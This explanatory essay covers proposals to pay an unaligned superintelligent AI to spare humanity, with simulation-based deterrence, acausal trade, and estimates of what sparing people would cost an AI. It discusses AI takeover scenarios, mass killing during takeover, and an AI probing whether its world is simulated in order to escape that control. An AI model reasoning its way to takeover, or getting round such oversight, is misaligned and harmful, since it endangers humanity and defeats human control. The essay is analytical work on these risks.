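# Paying an unaligned AI to spare humanity: shares of the future, coordination and the odds of alignment

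## The proposed trade and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue goals that people would endorse. Much of the writing about it concerns superintelligent AI, which would outperform humans at practically every kind of thinking. A *winning world* is a possible world in which alignment succeeds and humans control the resources of the future. A *losing world* is one in which an AI with goals foreign to humans takes control instead. Such an AI need not be hostile to humans. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would treat Earth as raw material and humans as a nuisance, since they might build a rival.

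Since 2007 a small number of writers, mostly on internet forums, have asked whether people in winning worlds could reward unaligned AIs for sparing humans in losing ones. In the simplest version, the AI in the losing world gives up one planet, Earth, and lets the humans keep it. In the winning world, people give ten planets to an AI of the same kind, which may fill them with paperclips. These figures come from David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the fullest statement of the idea. The winner in either world would control billions of galaxies, so giving up one planet or ten seems trivial.

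The trade is difficult because the two parties never meet. The AI that spares Earth lives in a world where humans have lost and have no power to reward it or withhold anything from it. The people who owe the ten planets live in a world where that AI never took over, so their Earth is safe whether or not they hand the planets over. No court can enforce the deal, and neither side has a deposit to forfeit. Each side has to give something up even though it would lose nothing in its own world by cheating.

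### Why ten planets for one could suit both sides

A paperclip maximiser has *linear values*. Twice the matter makes twice as many paperclips, which it values exactly twice as much. If each side is equally likely to win, then before the outcome is known, the deal is worth an average of 4.5 planets to the AI, which gains ten planets half the time and loses one the other half. Humans lose 4.5 planets on average (own arithmetic), so counted in planets alone, the trade is simply a transfer from people to the AI.

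If people had linear values too, no offer could work, because one large enough to tempt the AI would be too large for the humans. Changing the odds does not help as long as both sides agree on them, because both are weighing the same two quantities against each other.

A deal is possible because many people do not value planets this way. Each additional planet is worth less to them than the last. Someone who already has more planets than they could ever visit gains very little from ten more, but cares a great deal whether everyone they know is killed. They may well value one planet with living humans on it in a losing world more than ten surplus planets in a winning one.

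Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who measures how good a world is by adding up all the wellbeing in it, because those ten planets could have held flourishing lives. He supports it because, as part of his moral outlook, he does not want his friends and their children to die, and he expects enough other people to feel the same way to supply the planets.

How much an AI would want in return for sparing humanity also depends on its values. A paperclip maximiser would want a relatively large amount. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some huge but finite task, would gain almost nothing from one extra planet, so it would accept less.

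### Trading on a prediction

*Acausal trade* is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Philosophers know the reasoning from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets out an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Your choice cannot change what is already in the box, but people who take only the closed box tend to get the $1 million.

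Nate Soares (2022) points out in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. If money has linear value to you, you should leave the $1,000 behind as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the argument requires the predictor's act to vary with yours. If the predictor fills the closed box whatever you do, you should take both boxes. Soares's other example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. A clever agent would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the agent's.

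The same condition applies to the planets. If people in winning worlds would pay every AI regardless of its conduct, or would pay none, an AI has no reason to spare anyone. A paperclip maximiser has a motive to spare humans only if payment depends on it, because sparing them then gets it more paperclips. Soares insists on this in reply to readers who imagine that sophisticated agents are kind to one another on principle.

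Prediction does not fully solve the problem, because by the time the AI acts, it may already know that it is in a losing world and that the ten planets, if they exist at all, are somewhere else. An *updateless agent* follows the policy that looked best before it learned which world it is in, even after it finds out. The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being known to be honest and able to predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay the $100 on tails.

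Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, but after the toss paying simply costs $100. Nesov specifies that you did not hear of the game until the coin had landed, so you could not have bound yourself by contract to pay. He also asks the reader to suppose that the coin is deterministic and falls the same way in practically all parallel histories, so hardly any other copy of you is collecting the winnings. The remaining question is whether to honour a policy that would have been good to have.

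The main theories of rational choice differ on whether to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, would refuse, as would one following evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the act is evidence for. An agent following updateless decision theory would pay. In the comments under Nesov's post, one reader argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays on tails had better pay when the coin lands tails. Another objected that the coin had already landed and that handing over money now could not raise the chance of winning any.

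A third commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. The updateless view survives this example, but an updateless agent still has to judge which bargains it was likely to meet. If there is a chance *n* of meeting No-mega and otherwise you meet Omega, a policy of paying Omega is better when 4,950 × (1 − *n*) is greater than 10,000 × *n*, which holds for *n* below about 33% (own arithmetic).

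Both parties to the planet trade are in the same position as Nesov's player after the coin lands tails. An AI that knows it is in a losing world would be giving up a planet for the sake of a world it can see it is not in. People in a winning world would be giving up ten planets for the sake of humans who, as far as they can observe, never met with disaster.

### Simulation, or prediction alone

Matolcsi thinks the offer is easier to reason about when the AI does not know which world it is in, and his proposal is designed to keep it from knowing. People in a winning world, with help from superintelligent AIs, would run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would only have to fool a young AI that is just capable enough to take over a world. If software is not convincing enough, he suggests using real planets where life evolves under fake stars.

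When an unaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the people running the simulation watch what it does next. They approve if it secures its position and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leaves the humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it and its successors will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as far as necessary to stop them from destroying themselves. It must do this early, before it becomes clever or well-informed enough to work out whether its world is real. Trying to find out before the rewrite counts as a violation.

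An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe, on condition that it does not torture sentient beings there. One that does not comply is stopped, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on. Matolcsi sketches a scale in between:

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone on Earth | 10 planets |
| Kills some people while taking over | Less, in proportion to the number killed |
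| Permanently leaves at least some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but keeps them running as uploaded minds | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious in the way people are |
| Also improves life on Earth in ways people there do not object to | 10 planets more |

He calls ten "obviously a made-up number". The winners would run enough simulations that an AI, using its own estimate of how likely humans were to succeed, would think it clearly more likely than not that it was in one. They would also offer a reward worth well more to the AI than an Earth.

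A paperclip maximiser might assign probability *s* to being in a simulation. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*. Sparing them is the better choice when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above one in eleven, or about 9% (own arithmetic). If the AI is in the real world, it will become more confident of that as it spreads, because nobody would bother to simulate so much space. The order of the steps matters because the commitment is already part of its code by then.

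The other form of the offer doesn't use simulations. The AI in the losing world considers what people in winning worlds would do for an AI that spared its humans, and those people consider what AIs in losing worlds would have done in the hope of a reward. Matolcsi regards the two forms as basically the same trade, and that seems right about how much each side gives, but the parties need different things to make each form work. An AI that is unsure whether it is in a simulation can accept the simulated offer even if it cares only about what its acts cause, because sparing humans may lead people outside the simulation to reward it. An AI that is certain it has really taken over can accept only if it is updateless, or close to it. Without simulations, people also have to work out which AIs might have existed and what those AIs would want in return, whereas with simulations they have the AI in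 front of them.

The simulations also raise moral problems. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by willing actors. Otherwise, he thinks they would be owed an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. The simulated AI, however, cannot be played by an actor. If the winners refused on principle to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI in a losing world could infer that it was not in a simulation, and the scheme would fail.

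### From a threat to an offer

The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is a message that Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superintelligence. Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that is about to turn Earth into computing hardware because its only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. He planned to promise publicly in 2007 that, if a friendly AI were built instead, he would ask it to recreate the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations. He would shut the copy down before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it relented and rewrote itself to be friendly. The real rogue AI would have read the whole internet, so it would know of the promise and could not be sure that it was not the copy. Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and to act as though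 he had made that one.

Nelson's proposal was closer to deterrence than trade, and it suited an AI with a finite goal, such as completing a calculation. A calculation done in a simulation is still done, so Nelson could reward the simulated copy of the AI without giving it anything outside the simulation. But a paperclip maximiser may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. Matolcsi avoids this problem by offering ten real planets. He also asks for much less in return, since his AI may keep its goals and the rest of the universe.

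In a 2007 blog post, *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson called the plan a possible "last line of defense" and listed six ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before thinking about simulations, or its makers might have built in an axiom that its world is real. He thought the plan's chance of success was small but not negligible. Michael Vassar commented on the post that people might be unable to commit in advance to running the simulations once they had won.

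Later that month, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson credited the philosopher Adam Elga with a similar idea from 2004, with a human in place of the AI. Elga's Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him who will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders, and he cannot tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

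The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "anthropic capture". The EA Forum entry defines it as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would reward. According to Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom grouped it with other ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as sealing it off from the world and setting tripwires that shut it down. People also continued to discuss Nelson's version. *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to future AIs, has a section on "Rolf Nelson's attack".

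Soares wrote his 2022 post because he kept hearing that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Most of the post addresses people who hope to bargain with an AI before releasing it, often for half the universe. It discusses simulations only briefly, saying that he sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. When a commenter asked about parallel histories in which alignment succeeds, Soares, by Matolcsi's account, grudgingly agreed that a trade with those might work. But he doubted that there were enough such histories, that the survivors could guess what the AI wanted, and that they would choose to spend their resources this way.

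Matolcsi's 2024 reply takes up that comment thread because, he argues, Soares had refuted the weaker proposals and left the strongest out of his post. He does not claim that the argument is original, only that nobody had written it down as a concrete plan. Writing it down was also part of the plan, because an AI that comes across the post has some evidence that people unsure of their own success make such commitments. Matolcsi made one himself, promising to put a lot of his own resources into the simulations if he lives to see a winning world. He gave readers two weeks to find a flaw in the argument, after which he would say publicly whether he still stood by it.

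## What leaving people alive would cost an AI

Leaving people alive on Earth would slow an AI's early industrial growth, and the AI would lose far more from that delay than from giving up the planet. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the planet, so the AI would have to build more slowly at the start to keep people alive. It would also have to leave Earth's matter unused and let some sunlight through to them. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one counts only the loss of a planet.

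The *sparing cost*, *c*, is the fraction of the reachable universe that an AI gives up by leaving humans alive on Earth. The *reachable universe* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. Expressing the cost as a fraction is convenient because an AI with linear values loses the same fraction of value.

### Matter, sunlight and time

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) estimates how much of the universe is reachable from Earth. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the most distant galaxies recede too quickly for anything sent from here to catch them. Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach places currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total, and the average star has half the mass of the Sun. Together the stars have between 10²⁶ and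 10²⁸ times the mass of Earth (own arithmetic).

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, a figure that comes up often in this debate. Its share of all the starlight in the reachable universe is far smaller. Ord puts the sunlight that Earth intercepts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and all reachable starlight at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so Earth's share is about one part in 2 × 10²⁹ (own arithmetic).

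An AI would lose more from delay, because delay shrinks the whole sphere it can reach. Light that leaves a year later reaches about one light year less far in every direction. Taking one light year off a radius of 16.5 billion light years removes roughly one part in 5 billion of the volume. Ord puts the loss at three galaxies for every year of delay, or thousands of stars every second. At that rate, an AI that gave up the whole solar system would lose about as much as one that started a thousandth of a second late (own arithmetic).

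| What the AI gives up | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1 part in 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Earth's matter | 1 part in 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| The Sun's whole output | 1 part in 10²⁰ |
| One day's delay | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| One month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion |

(The last row is Ord's; the others are own arithmetic from his figures.)

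Ord finds that the relative loss from delay is much the same at any constant spacecraft speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The proportions do depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, these limits may not apply, and the loss from delay would need recalculating.

### How long the delay would be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. His estimate rests mainly on how long sparing people would delay the AI. Industry growing at full speed would ruin the climate, and he expects that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by something closer to a month than a year. The delay depends on how fast the AI's technology and industry are growing at the time. Soares and his colleagues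 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that growth to be extremely fast. Christiano finds their view implausible, but thinks it would imply a delay of hours or days. An AI could also develop slightly faster by burning the biosphere for energy, but he considers this gain negligible.

His range fits Ord's figures well. One part in a billion corresponds to a delay of five years and one part in a trillion to about two days, and Christiano's month falls between them (own arithmetic).

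Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar answer in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's industry by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would give up probably well under a billionth of its eventual resources. It would give up the most by preserving Earth's environment. It would give up less by boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter, and less still by scanning their brains and running them as software, which might take around a trillionth of its resources. An AI with only a weak reason to spare people might therefore choose one of the less demanding options. Matolcsi wants people to live freely on Earth, which is the most demanding option, but Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth.

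Matolcsi uses a more cautious figure. He would be surprised if sparing humanity delayed an AI by more than a year, and he estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise reach. That is about 50 times Ord's figure, which allows for competition from aliens. Ord counts only the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach, but if other civilisations are spreading too, a delayed AI also loses whatever they reach first.

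Suppose an alien civilisation is approaching from every side, and both it and the AI expand at close to the speed of light. Each year the AI delays then moves their eventual border inwards by about half a light year. A one-year delay would lose the AI one part in 100 million of its territory if the border were about 150 million light years away (own arithmetic, ignoring the expansion of space). That is less than a hundredth of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, so Matolcsi's ceiling is generous unless expanding aliens are quite close.

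All these fractions are tiny, but they are fractions of the reachable universe, so a month's delay loses the AI about a quarter of a galaxy. Ten planets would be far too little to make up for that, and a serious offer to a paperclip maximiser would have to be in galaxies or large pieces of them. A quarter of a galaxy is still less than one person's share if the winners divide the reachable universe equally.

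Ord argues that waiting a year before setting out would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of surviving until launch, by even one part in 5 billion. He likewise says in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters. By the same reasoning, an AI with linear values should accept a year's delay in exchange for anything it values at more than one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, but should refuse if the delay brings even a slightly larger risk of losing everything.

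### Why a low cost is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) against people who conclude from figures like these that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures its light. If the AI left a hole so that Earth still got its sunlight, it would lose 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, to send you about $77, the same fraction of his fortune, just because he can afford it.

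Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would have a use for the last bit of sunlight. Companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and that training favours systems that keep trying. If a company's AI left for the woods with one solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Even if many AIs were content with a few gigawatts, a single AI that wanted all the sunlight would be enough to leave people with none.

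He also doesn't think people could earn their sunlight by working. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. It doesn't imply that humans can produce more from Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but feeding them wasn't always profitable.

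Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* attacked its Arnault analogy. One pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and that humanity is not an obvious choice for an AI with countless other uses for its wealth. Another reader thought that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. The first reader also complained that Yudkowsky had not answered Christiano, who thinks an AI might well care about humans a tiny amount. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in.

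In a similar dispute under Greenblatt's notes, one commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe can still be a galaxy with a hundred billion suns, and that a slight preference for keeping Earth would not outweigh everything else an AI could do with a galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, where the AI is willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has. He thought this was fairly natural for a mind, while the commenter thought it was natural for humans but a poor fit for a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning.

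Matolcsi's trade doesn't depend on who is right about this, since it offers the AI something in return for sparing people. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to expect an AI to spare people merely because doing so would take few resources, but it leaves open whether an AI would spare them if offered enough in return. In the same essay, he gives a figure that suggests survival would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth (own arithmetic).

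Another commenter argued that killing people would also have disadvantages for the AI. People would fight back, other agents might come to distrust an AI that kills for raw materials, and the matter in human bodies is easy to get elsewhere. If these disadvantages would set the AI back more than a month's delay, sparing people would save it resources overall. The reply was that a sufficiently capable AI could release a disease that spread around the world before anyone noticed symptoms, or machines small enough to enter the bloodstream, and then there would be no fight. The commenter doubted this, because he expected earlier technology to have given the world some defence by then. How much the AI would give up by sparing people therefore depends considerably on how much resistance it would face, which depends on how far ahead of everyone else it is.

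### The risk of a slower start

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the most serious case for a higher estimate of the AI's loss in an exchange with Matolcsi. He first argued that an AI unable to turn Earth into the ideal base for expansion would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. When Matolcsi replied with his figure for a year's delay, Habryka conceded that an AI certain of victory might not lose much by sparing people, though he still thought the loss too large to be worth it. He said much of the loss comes earlier, because leaving humans alive threatens the victory itself. During each extra year on Earth, someone might build a rival AI, an asteroid might strike, or something else might remove the AI from power.

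A small risk of this kind would outweigh everything in the table. If sparing people adds a one-in-a-million chance that the AI loses everything, an AI with linear values should count that as losing one millionth of the reachable universe, the same amount it would lose from a 5,000-year delay at Ord's rate (own arithmetic). That loss would be a thousand times the top of Christiano's range.

Christiano answers that a powerful AI would need very few resources to make the risk from humans very small. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares had suggested that taking humans apart would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent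 guards to every person, using an amount of energy that is not large compared with what people need to live.

That seems right for an AI that already controls the world, but it doesn't help much with an AI still trying to take control. Matolcsi accepts that the takeover could be very violent until the AI can prevent anyone from building another, but he doesn't see why it would then need to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

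Even after humans have lost, competition between AIs could increase how much each would give up by sparing them. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If several AIs are fighting over the future, expanding a few days sooner gains them almost nothing as a group, but it may give one of them a much larger share. An AI that slowed down alone to protect people could lose most of what it hoped to win. If all of them slowed down by a month, they would together lose only about one part in 60 billion, so how much they give up depends on whether they can make and keep such an agreement. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make any such contest short.

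### Killing during the takeover and after it

The AI incurs these costs at different times. Any risk from leaving opponents alive comes during the takeover. The delay comes next, while the AI's industry is still mostly on Earth and the AI may not yet be able to predict whether anyone will pay it. It loses sunlight only when it starts to enclose the Sun, and by then it will know much more. An AI could spare people at first and kill them later if it decided no payment was coming. It would then recover the sunlight and the planet, but not the lost time, which is nearly all of the cost.

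A payment that covers the delay does little to prevent killing during the takeover. Suppose that killing a large number of people would raise an AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point. An AI that wants the whole reachable universe would value that increase at one hundredth of the universe, which is 50 million times what it would lose from a year's delay at Ord's rate. A payment of one billionth of the universe could persuade it not to kill them only if killing them improved its chance by less than one in a billion (own arithmetic).

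It is unclear how often mass killing would help an AI to win. Christiano thinks this is especially plausible for weaker AIs, which might carry out threats or have no other way to be sure that humans couldn't stop them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected an AI only slightly smarter than humanity to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without people, because humans might otherwise launch missiles or build a competitor.

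Greenblatt thought this less certain, because an AI might want human allies for a while, and killing people early could provoke a stronger response than continuing to gain power quietly. He cited *AI 2027*, a published scenario of an AI takeover, in which he thought killing people at the end barely changed the AI's prospects. He added that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Another commenter replied that coup leaders spare people because they want to rule them, which an AI has no need to do.

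Greenblatt's notes give estimates based on these considerations. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50% of people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His broad definition of death includes altering people's minds against their will so drastically that they become very different people, and uploading them if they would object on reflection.

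The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. That motive might be a little concern for people or a payment from someone else, so his figures already allow for trades like Matolcsi's. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail anyway. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay matters far more to them than it would to a patient AI. They might be in a race that they can't agree to slow down, or they might never act on such a minor priority. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

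After allowing for AIs that care a great deal about people or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. If industry does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

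Later, in the comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%, but noted that this depends heavily on what counts as extinction. He thought it about 35% likely that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than one part in 10 billion on keeping people alive.

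A small payment could prevent most of the deaths from industrial expansion if the AIs trusted that it would be made and could agree to slow down. On Greenblatt's original figures, even if a payment prevented all of those deaths, about a quarter of humanity, some two billion people, would still be expected to die in the takeover.

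## How many people's shares would cover the price

In his exchange with Habryka, Matolcsi calculated that 80 people could cover his ceiling for the sparing cost, one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, by giving away their entire shares of the future. He used the *equal-share model*, which assumes that the roughly 8 billion people alive in a winning world divide the reachable universe equally. He meant the model as a rough guide and said he didn't expect exactly this division.

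An equal division of the reachable galaxies would give everyone 2.5 galaxies, or 250 billion stars, and the 80 givers would hand over 200 galaxies in total (own arithmetic). These figures use Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies and an assumed 100 billion stars in each, as does *If the stars were given out today*, an essay that divides the stars in proportion to people's present wealth.

Few people would give away everything they own, but a larger group could give less each:

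people needed = 8 billion × payment ÷ fraction of a share each person gives

The table sets the payment equal to the sparing cost. This is the break-even price when alignment is as likely to succeed as to fail, and the price rises if success is less likely.

| Sparing cost | Whole shares | People giving 10% each | People giving 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (a small added risk to the AI's rule) | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
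| 1 in 100 million (Matolcsi's ceiling) | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion (top of Christiano's range) | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 1 in 5 billion (Ord, one year's delay) | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 1 in 60 billion (one month's delay) | 0.13 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 in a trillion (bottom of Christiano's range) | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |

(Own arithmetic, with people rounded up to whole numbers.)

Matolcsi thinks people could quite easily raise one part in 10 million of the future, ten times his ceiling price, which would take 800 whole shares. If one person in a thousand contributed, the ceiling price would take 2.5 million stars from each of them and leave each with more than 249 billion (own arithmetic). The payment only becomes hard to raise if it also has to stop an AI from killing people to win. Compensating the AI for losing even one percentage point of its chance of taking over would take 80 million whole shares,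 or 1% of every person's share (own arithmetic).

The model also simplifies the decision. People give what they own, so the givers have to agree with each other, but nobody else can block them. Habryka thinks the payment would probably be a mistake, but he told Matolcsi he didn't want to stop others from spending their part of the universe on it, and with equal private shares he couldn't. The givers might still break their promises or leave it to others to pay, but those are separate problems.

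### What a giver would lose

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026), a LessWrong post about who should own the galaxies, gives a reason to doubt that people would give away even 1% of their share. It accepts that luxuries such as bigger mansions bring quickly diminishing returns. But living and thinking use up negentropy, roughly the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. The post argues that the number of years a person can live therefore grows almost in proportion to what they own. If so, someone who gave away 1% of their share would shorten a very long life by about 1%.

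How much that matters depends on how long people expect to live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs what people now alive would gain and lose if superintelligence were built. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. In his simplest model, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

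Bostrom deliberately leaves out trade between superintelligences and noncausal decision theories, but his figures give a sense of what the payment would mean to one person. Suppose everyone contributes equally to a payment of one part in 100 million, and lifespan falls in proportion to resources. Each person would lose about seven minutes of their 1,400 years if alignment succeeds (own arithmetic), and in return would keep their remaining 40 years if it fails.

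At even odds, someone who cared only about their own lifespan could give away at most 40/1,400 (2.9%) of their share without losing more years than the trade gained them. Covering Matolcsi's ceiling would take 2,800 such people. If a full share instead provided a billion years of life, each person would give at most one part in 25 million of it, and covering the ceiling would take 2 billion people. If it provided more than 4 billion years, all of humanity together would fall short (own arithmetic).

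So the 80-person estimate holds only if those people either stop caring about extra years at some point or care about someone besides themselves. The second condition seems easy to meet, and Matolcsi meets it. Also, accidents and other causes of death limit Bostrom's 1,400 years, not a shortage of galaxies, so someone expecting to live that long could give away nearly everything without shortening their life.

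### Ownership in a few hands

Much recent writing on wealth after advanced AI predicts very unequal shares. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital needs workers, and hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Full automation would remove that limit, and they expect it to leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of all the galaxies.

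Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument that the distribution of wealth would instead stay as it is now. Once AI does all the work, nobody could get rich by working or founding a company. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

Either outcome would make the price easier to cover. If the universe were divided in proportion to present wealth, anyone with a hundred-millionth of the world's wealth could cover Matolcsi's ceiling alone. Taking the world's private wealth as a round $500 trillion, that share is $5 million today. A thousand people with $5,000 each could also cover it together (own arithmetic).

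*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a similar illustration, in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. After 16 doublings of that wealth, this would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The essay still warns of a locked-in ruling caste, and the main difficulty that concentrated wealth poses for paying the AI is also that so few people would make the decision.

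Suppose each owner independently has a 1% chance of being willing to pay, and any one of them could afford it. With a thousand owners, at least one would almost certainly pay. With ten, the chance is a little under 10%, and with one it is 1% (own arithmetic). With 8 billion equal owners, the payment goes ahead even if only one person in a million would give 1% of their share.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) describes how a single owner might emerge. The head of an AI company gets the AI to follow him, keeps up a veneer of deniability, and buys off the few people whose help he needs, who would be far fewer than all the world's property owners. He alone could then decide whether to make the payment, and everyone else could only try to persuade him.

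The essay itself rejects the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence and let people trade company shares for galaxies. If property rights fail because an unaligned AI takes over, the calculation doesn't change, since nobody in that world would be paying anyway. The failure matters only if people keep control of the future but no longer own separate parts of it.

### Tradable shares and shares nobody can sell

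In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, ownership of space starts out widely spread. The project, whose named authors for this work include Greenblatt, wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Contra AI 2040*, people in the epilogue receive claims on space resources and can sell them, so the wealthy buy up other people's galaxies and existing inequality carries over into space. *Contra AI 2040* compares this to post-Soviet privatisation, in which ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, leaving a few people in control within a decade.

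A market in galaxies would help someone who wants to pay an AI. A small group could buy the 200 galaxies from people who would rather have something on Earth, and the sellers wouldn't need to agree with the group's reasons. But the market would also gradually reduce the number of owners, and so the number of people who could decide to pay.

*Contra AI 2040* proposes forbidding people to sell, pledge or lease their share, directly or indirectly. It cites existing limits, such as the bans on selling organs and on signing over Social Security benefits. All 8 billion people would then keep a share, but they might be unable to give any of it to an AI. They might still be able to keep a galaxy and fill it with paperclips themselves, depending on whether the authorities treated that as an indirect transfer. The rule would need an exception for such gifts to keep the trade possible.

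The payment also depends on when resources are divided. *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10% at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. A group paying entirely out of the first release would need 800 whole shares instead of 80 (own arithmetic). *Contra AI 2040* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years first and adding further shells later. That first sphere covers only a small part of the Milky Way, so nobody would own a whole galaxy to give, and the payment would have to wait.

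The epilogue also includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. They could cover Matolcsi's ceiling with one part in 10 million of what they received (own arithmetic), and would presumably be more willing than most people to do so. *Contra AI 2040* describes the plan as one of the least likely parts of the scenario and predicts that people would find ways to look altruistic for the reward.

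### Control by states

Present law doesn't clearly give anyone a share of the galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty says that countries should use space in the interests of all countries, but The Space Review reports that they don't all agree on what that means. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on space mining, and groups of countries have drawn up rules such as the Artemis Accords. All this concerns mining, which is very different from dividing galaxies, but so far states have made the rules.

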